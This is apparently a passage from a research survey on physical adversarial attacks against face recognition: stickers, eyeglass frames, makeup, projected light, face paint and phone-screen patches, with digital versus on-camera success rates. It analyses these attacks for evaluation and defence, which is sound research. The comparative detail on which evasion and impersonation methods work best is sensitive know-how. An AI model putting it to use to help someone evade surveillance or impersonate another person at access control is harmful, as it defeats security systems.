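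Defenders could trust PGD training against wearable attacks if the second version clearly outperformed the first on every object without losing much clean accuracy. Testing the fourth version would show whether one network can resist both kinds of attack. If its accuracy under both stayed within a few points of its clean accuracy, at a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000, defenders could use a single method. If it resisted PGD only by giving up protection against masks, they would need a separate defence for objects.

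## Whether simulated success rates hold in front of a camera

The success rates so far for wearable attacks come from edited image files, except for a few trials with printed glasses, masks and patches. When people wear or hold the patterns in front of a camera, the attacks usually succeed less often. The drop ranges from none to complete failure.

### What happens to a pattern on the way to the network

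*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zheng, Fan and colleagues, 2021) lists how a worn sticker differs from the computed one. The printer and camera change its colours. It bends with the skin and never sits exactly where the attacker planned. The wearer also turns, smiles or steps into different light. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) adds effects of the camera itself, such as lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and compression. A face further away also covers fewer pixels. The system then rotates, crops and resizes the face to fit the network's input.

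Shifting or blurring easily weakens ordinary PGD noise because neighbouring values can change in opposite directions. If the gradient's signs at neighbouring pixels are unrelated and the noise shifts by one pixel, about half of the changes raise the loss and half lower it, so the estimated effect is zero on average. A pattern made of blocks ten pixels wide would keep about 90% of its effect after the same shift. Blurring can also cancel the noise, since neighbouring changes of 8, −8, 8 and −8 average to zero.

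Kurakin and colleagues' printed adversarial images still fooled the classifier after being photographed, but under favourable conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) point out in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that the camera faced the printouts almost straight on, and that software then warped and cropped each photograph to match the original. Since nobody can reproduce the noise in these images on their own skin, Saha and Sim (2022) search instead over synthesised beards, scars and expressions in *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?*

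### Averaging over random transformations

The usual remedy is *expectation over transformation* (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker chooses a range *T* of transformations *t*, such as rotations and changes of brightness, and looks for a perturbation that raises the average loss over all of them:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(t(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

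Athalye and colleagues aim at a chosen label and penalise visible differences instead of setting a fixed budget, but they also use projected gradient descent. At each step, the attacker draws *k* random transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and follows the average:

$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(t_i(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Suppose a pattern has only two values, the step size is 2, and the attacker draws four views. An ordinary PGD attacker uses only the straight-on view, where both gradient entries are positive, and so raises both values. An EOT attacker averages the gradient over all four views, gets (−0.5, 1.5), and so lowers the first value and raises the second. The last two columns give the estimated change in the loss.

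| View | Gradient | Ordinary step (2, 2) | EOT step (−2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | (6, 1) | +14 | −10 |
| Rotated | (−3, 2) | −2 | +10 |
| Darker | (−2, 1) | −2 | +6 |
| Further away | (−3, 2) | −2 | +10 |
| Average | (−0.5, 1.5) | +2 | +4 |

The ordinary step helps the attack in one view and hurts it in the other three. The EOT step is better for an attacker who can't control the view, because it helps in those three views and hurts only in the first.

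Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 200 simulated designs for 3D objects, each with a random target label. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of random views. They manufactured two objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59, although it had classified unaltered copies correctly every time. The simulated rates varied widely between designs, so we can't tell from the 83.4% average how much the attack's success rate fell when these two objects were manufactured.

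EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen range, and a wider range generally needs a larger perturbation. In preliminary tests, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations, which work on many images, were no more inherently robust to transformations than ordinary ones.

### Stickers and frames, on screen and on camera

Researchers usually treat a simulated success rate as an upper limit on the physical one, which assumes that the simulation covers everything the camera could record.

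*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports digital and camera success rates for FaceAdv, an attack that uses three small stickers on the face. The team fitted the stickers to a 3D model of each face and varied the pose, distance and lighting while computing the attack. Ten volunteers then sat facing a camera 50 cm away for 20 seconds. Each of the three target systems classified faces as one of 153 people. For comparison, the team recreated the generated eyeglass frames from Sharif and colleagues' 2019 paper. Each cell gives the digital success rate followed by the camera rate, in per cent.

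| Goal | Attack | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | FaceAdv | 84.0 → 75.0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| | Eyeglass frames | 86.5 → 50.0 | 99.5 → 50.0 | 93.0 → 62.5 |
| Impersonation | FaceAdv | 63.2 → 4.2 | 88.7 → 29.2 | 94.5 → 54.2 |
| | Eyeglass frames | 14.8 → 0 | 70.8 → 0 | 25.7 → 0 |

FaceAdv's average impersonation rate fell from 82% in digital tests to 29% in front of a camera. That is a drop of 53 percentage points, or nearly two thirds, so the 50% reduction that Shen and colleagues report understates it. Dodging held up much better, probably because it succeeds with any wrong answer.

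These rates are less precise than you would expect from the paper's 3,300 impersonation frames per system. Nearly all of them, including those for other distances and poses, are multiples of 1/24, so the team may have scored each pair of attacker and victim as a single success or failure. In that case, 54.2% is 13 of 24 pairs, with a 95% interval of 35% to 72%, and 4.2% is 1 of 24, with an interval of 1% to 20%. Even then, the fall from the digital rates is too large to be chance.

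Shen and colleagues say the frames failed because they cover a small area and because the target models had large training sets. Their version of the frames may also have been weaker than the original. It achieved an 11% impersonation success rate on camera against VGGFace, whereas Sharif and colleagues reported an average of 70% across their models.

Physical conditions affected ArcFace most. FaceAdv's dodging rate against it fell from 87.5% at 30 cm to 75% at 50 cm and 37.5% at 70 cm. The impersonation rate rose from 4% to 29% when the wearer turned right and fell to zero when the wearer turned left. The stickers for this model were mainly on the left side of the face, so turning right exposed them to the camera and turning left hid them.

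### When the camera favours the attacker

A simulation can also understate the physical success rate if it leaves out something that makes recognition harder. For example, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, used FaceNet to help choose natural-looking makeup for 20 people. They then tested the makeup against ArcFace, first in edited photographs and then on people walking down a corridor with two cameras.

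| Makeup | Recognised in edited photographs | Recognised in corridor frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 47.57% |
| Random | 100% | 33.73% |
| Adversarial | 0% | 1.22% |

Random makeup had no effect on recognition in the edited photographs, but it reduced recognitions in the corridor by 29%. Many corridor frames were presumably already close to the recognition threshold, so a small change was enough to prevent a match. Adversarial makeup reduced corridor recognitions by 97% and was almost as effective on skin as in the edited photographs. However, the system already failed on more than half of the corridor frames without makeup.

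The scoring rule can also favour the attacker. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) projected computed patterns onto people's faces in a room with fixed lighting. They tested two open models and one commercial system, with thresholds that wrongly accept 1 in 10,000 non-matching pairs. They used FaceNet to compute the patterns for the commercial system.

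| Goal | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating one fixed celebrity | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Dodging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

An impersonation counted as successful if any frame in about 30 seconds of video matched the target. If the system checked 300 frames and each had an independent 1% chance of matching, the attempt would succeed 95% of the time, while counting matching frames would give a rate of 1%. Real frames aren't independent, so the effect is smaller, but the success rate of 23 in 25 still can't be compared with FaceAdv's 54.2%. The any-frame rule suits a door that opens after a single match, but not dodging on a street with surveillance cameras, where the attacker would have to avoid recognition in nearly every frame.

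Nguyen and colleagues give no digital success rates for the same patterns, so the trial shows that projected light can work but not how much the success rate drops in front of a camera. Strong room light, an extreme pose or an unfocused projector could make the attack fail. Light over most of the face could also make it fail, because the system then sometimes found no face. Lookalikes were no easier to impersonate. Attempts on each person's five most similar faces in a database succeeded 44 times out of 50 on FaceNet and 39 out of 50 on SphereFace.

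### The hat sticker and the choice of threshold

*AdvHat* (2019), by Komkov and Petiushko, attacked a 100-layer ArcFace network with a printed rectangular sticker on a hat. The attacker simulates how the sticker bends. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), this helps the sticker keep working when the angle or head pose changes.

Zheng and colleagues retested this attack on ten people and compared it with their own forehead sticker, PadvFace. PadvFace also models colour errors, and its computation gives more weight to easy conditions at first and brings in harder ones later. The wearers kept a neutral expression under normal light while the camera moved by up to five degrees.

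The reported results are cosine similarities rather than success rates. For dodging, the average similarity to the wearer's own photograph fell from 0.92 without a sticker to 0.38 with AdvHat and 0.31 with PadvFace. For impersonation, the similarity to the victim rose from 0.09 to 0.24 with AdvHat and 0.30 with PadvFace.

Whether these changes count as successes depends on the threshold. The ArcFace thresholds that Rosberg and colleagues list correspond to cosines of about 0.24, 0.31 and 0.38. If they suit this network too, the number of people out of ten whose average similarity crosses the threshold would be:

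| False accept rate | AdvHat, dodging | PadvFace, dodging | AdvHat, impersonation | PadvFace, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The same photographs could therefore support a claim that AdvHat never hides its wearer or a claim that it usually does. Dodging is also unusually hard here because the starting similarity is 0.92.

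Modelling the printer's and camera's colour errors lowered the dodging similarity by a further 0.03 to 0.07 for the three people tested. A change of expression could have a larger effect. When one wearer opened their mouth, the similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.65 with a sticker computed only from neutral photographs, and reached 0.54 with one computed from several expressions.

### Face paint and phone screens in 2026

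Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, looked for simple painted patterns that would hide anyone's face. The attacker adjusts only the width, angle and colours of stripes or chevrons. The team first used an image generator to put the patterns on 92 photographs of 32 people, then painted three of the patterns on 20 volunteers. They took 1,120 photographs in five poses at two distances. The table shows the average share of matching pairs that ten face models recognised.

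| Pattern | Generated images | Painted faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Chevrons, any colours | 26.2% | 80.2% |
| Stripes, limited colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |

The simulation ranked the three patterns correctly but greatly overstated their effect. The chevrons' advantage over the stripes shrank from 43 percentage points in simulation to less than 3 on painted faces, and the stripes worked slightly better in three of the ten painted-face tests.

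The simulation was a worse guide to which models were vulnerable. In generated images with chevrons, a version of FaceNet recognised slightly more pairs than a 100-layer IResNet (16.2% against 11.7%). On painted faces, the IResNet did much better, recognising 95.0% compared with FaceNet's 48.7%.

Part of the gap comes from the easier task, since the team photographed each volunteer on a single day in steady light and set each model's threshold on the volunteers' unpainted photographs. The patterns lowered the similarity scores, but often not below the threshold.

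Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed patches on a phone held near the attacker's mouth. They computed the patches on ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, and tested them on a commercial face recognition camera whose model they didn't know. Five volunteers each used five patches per method, five times per patch. The researchers also compared the patches digitally on Face++ and MobileFaceNet, where a lower similarity means a stronger attack.

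| Patch | Similarity, Face++ | Similarity, MobileFaceNet | Dodging on the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling-Attack | 0.804 | 0.20 | 24% |
| FaceOff | 0.787 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Adversarial Mask | 0.784 | 0.30 | 28% |
| New method | 0.777 | 0.17 | 48% |
| New method, smoothed | 0.755 | 0.15 | 56% |

Both digital tests identified the two best patches. Face++ also ranked the three older patches consistently with the camera results, while MobileFaceNet put the Adversarial Mask last, but the camera rates for those three are too close together for this difference to mean much. Zolfi and colleagues designed the Adversarial Mask to wrap around a face, so showing it on a flat screen is an unfair test. Leonenkova and colleagues state that neither a blank screen nor a random pattern stopped the camera from recognising people, but they give no rates for these controls.

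### Systems with liveness checks

Many deployed systems also run a *liveness check*, which tries to confirm that the camera sees a living person and not a photograph or a mask. A pattern that fools the recognition network may still fail this check. Shen and colleagues limited the area of their stickers partly for this reason, but they attacked only the recognition part of the system. Leonenkova and colleagues did not test the manufacturer's defences either.

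The strongest evidence comes from AT3D, an attack that covers part of the face with a 3D-printed piece. Wei and colleagues report that it got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems, but this count doesn't measure how often an attempt succeeds. They also say the field lacks standard tests that combine liveness checks with varied lighting and several kinds of camera.

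Several volunteers in Borsukiewicz and colleagues' study reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore adversarial paint. The team suspects that a strict threshold was the reason. There was no count of attempts and no comparison with random paint, so it is unclear whether the computed pattern mattered. It is also unclear whether the recognition network or some other check rejected the volunteers.

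### Predicting a camera rate from a digital one

In trials that measured both digital and on-camera success rates, some attacks lost a larger share of their success on camera than others. Testers therefore cannot estimate on-camera rates by reducing every digital rate by the same proportion.

| Attack | Share of the digital success rate left on camera |
|---|---|
| FaceAdv, dodging | 89–100% |
| FaceAdv, impersonation | 7–57% |
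| Generated eyeglass frames, dodging | 50–67% |
| Generated eyeglass frames, impersonation | 0% |
| Painted chevrons, dodging | 27% |
| Painted stripes, dodging | 56% |
| Adversarial makeup, dodging | 99% |

The change in similarity is probably a better basis for predicting camera results than the success rate. Suppose a pattern lowers the cosine similarity by 0.4 both on screen and on camera, and the recognition threshold is 0.3. A wearer who starts at 0.9 drops to 0.5 and is still recognised, while one who starts at 0.5 drops to 0.1 and is not. The success rates would differ completely, even though the pattern's effect carried over to the camera equally well.

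A convincing study would put the same patterns, both weak and strong, on the same people digitally and physically, and score both sets of images with the same models, thresholds and counting rule. Researchers could use part of the data to estimate how the shift in similarity changes on camera, then predict the success rates for people, cameras and models they had held back. About 400 independent pairs would be enough to measure each camera rate to within 5 percentage points. If the predictions were about that accurate, a digital test could replace most camera trials for the same kind of object.
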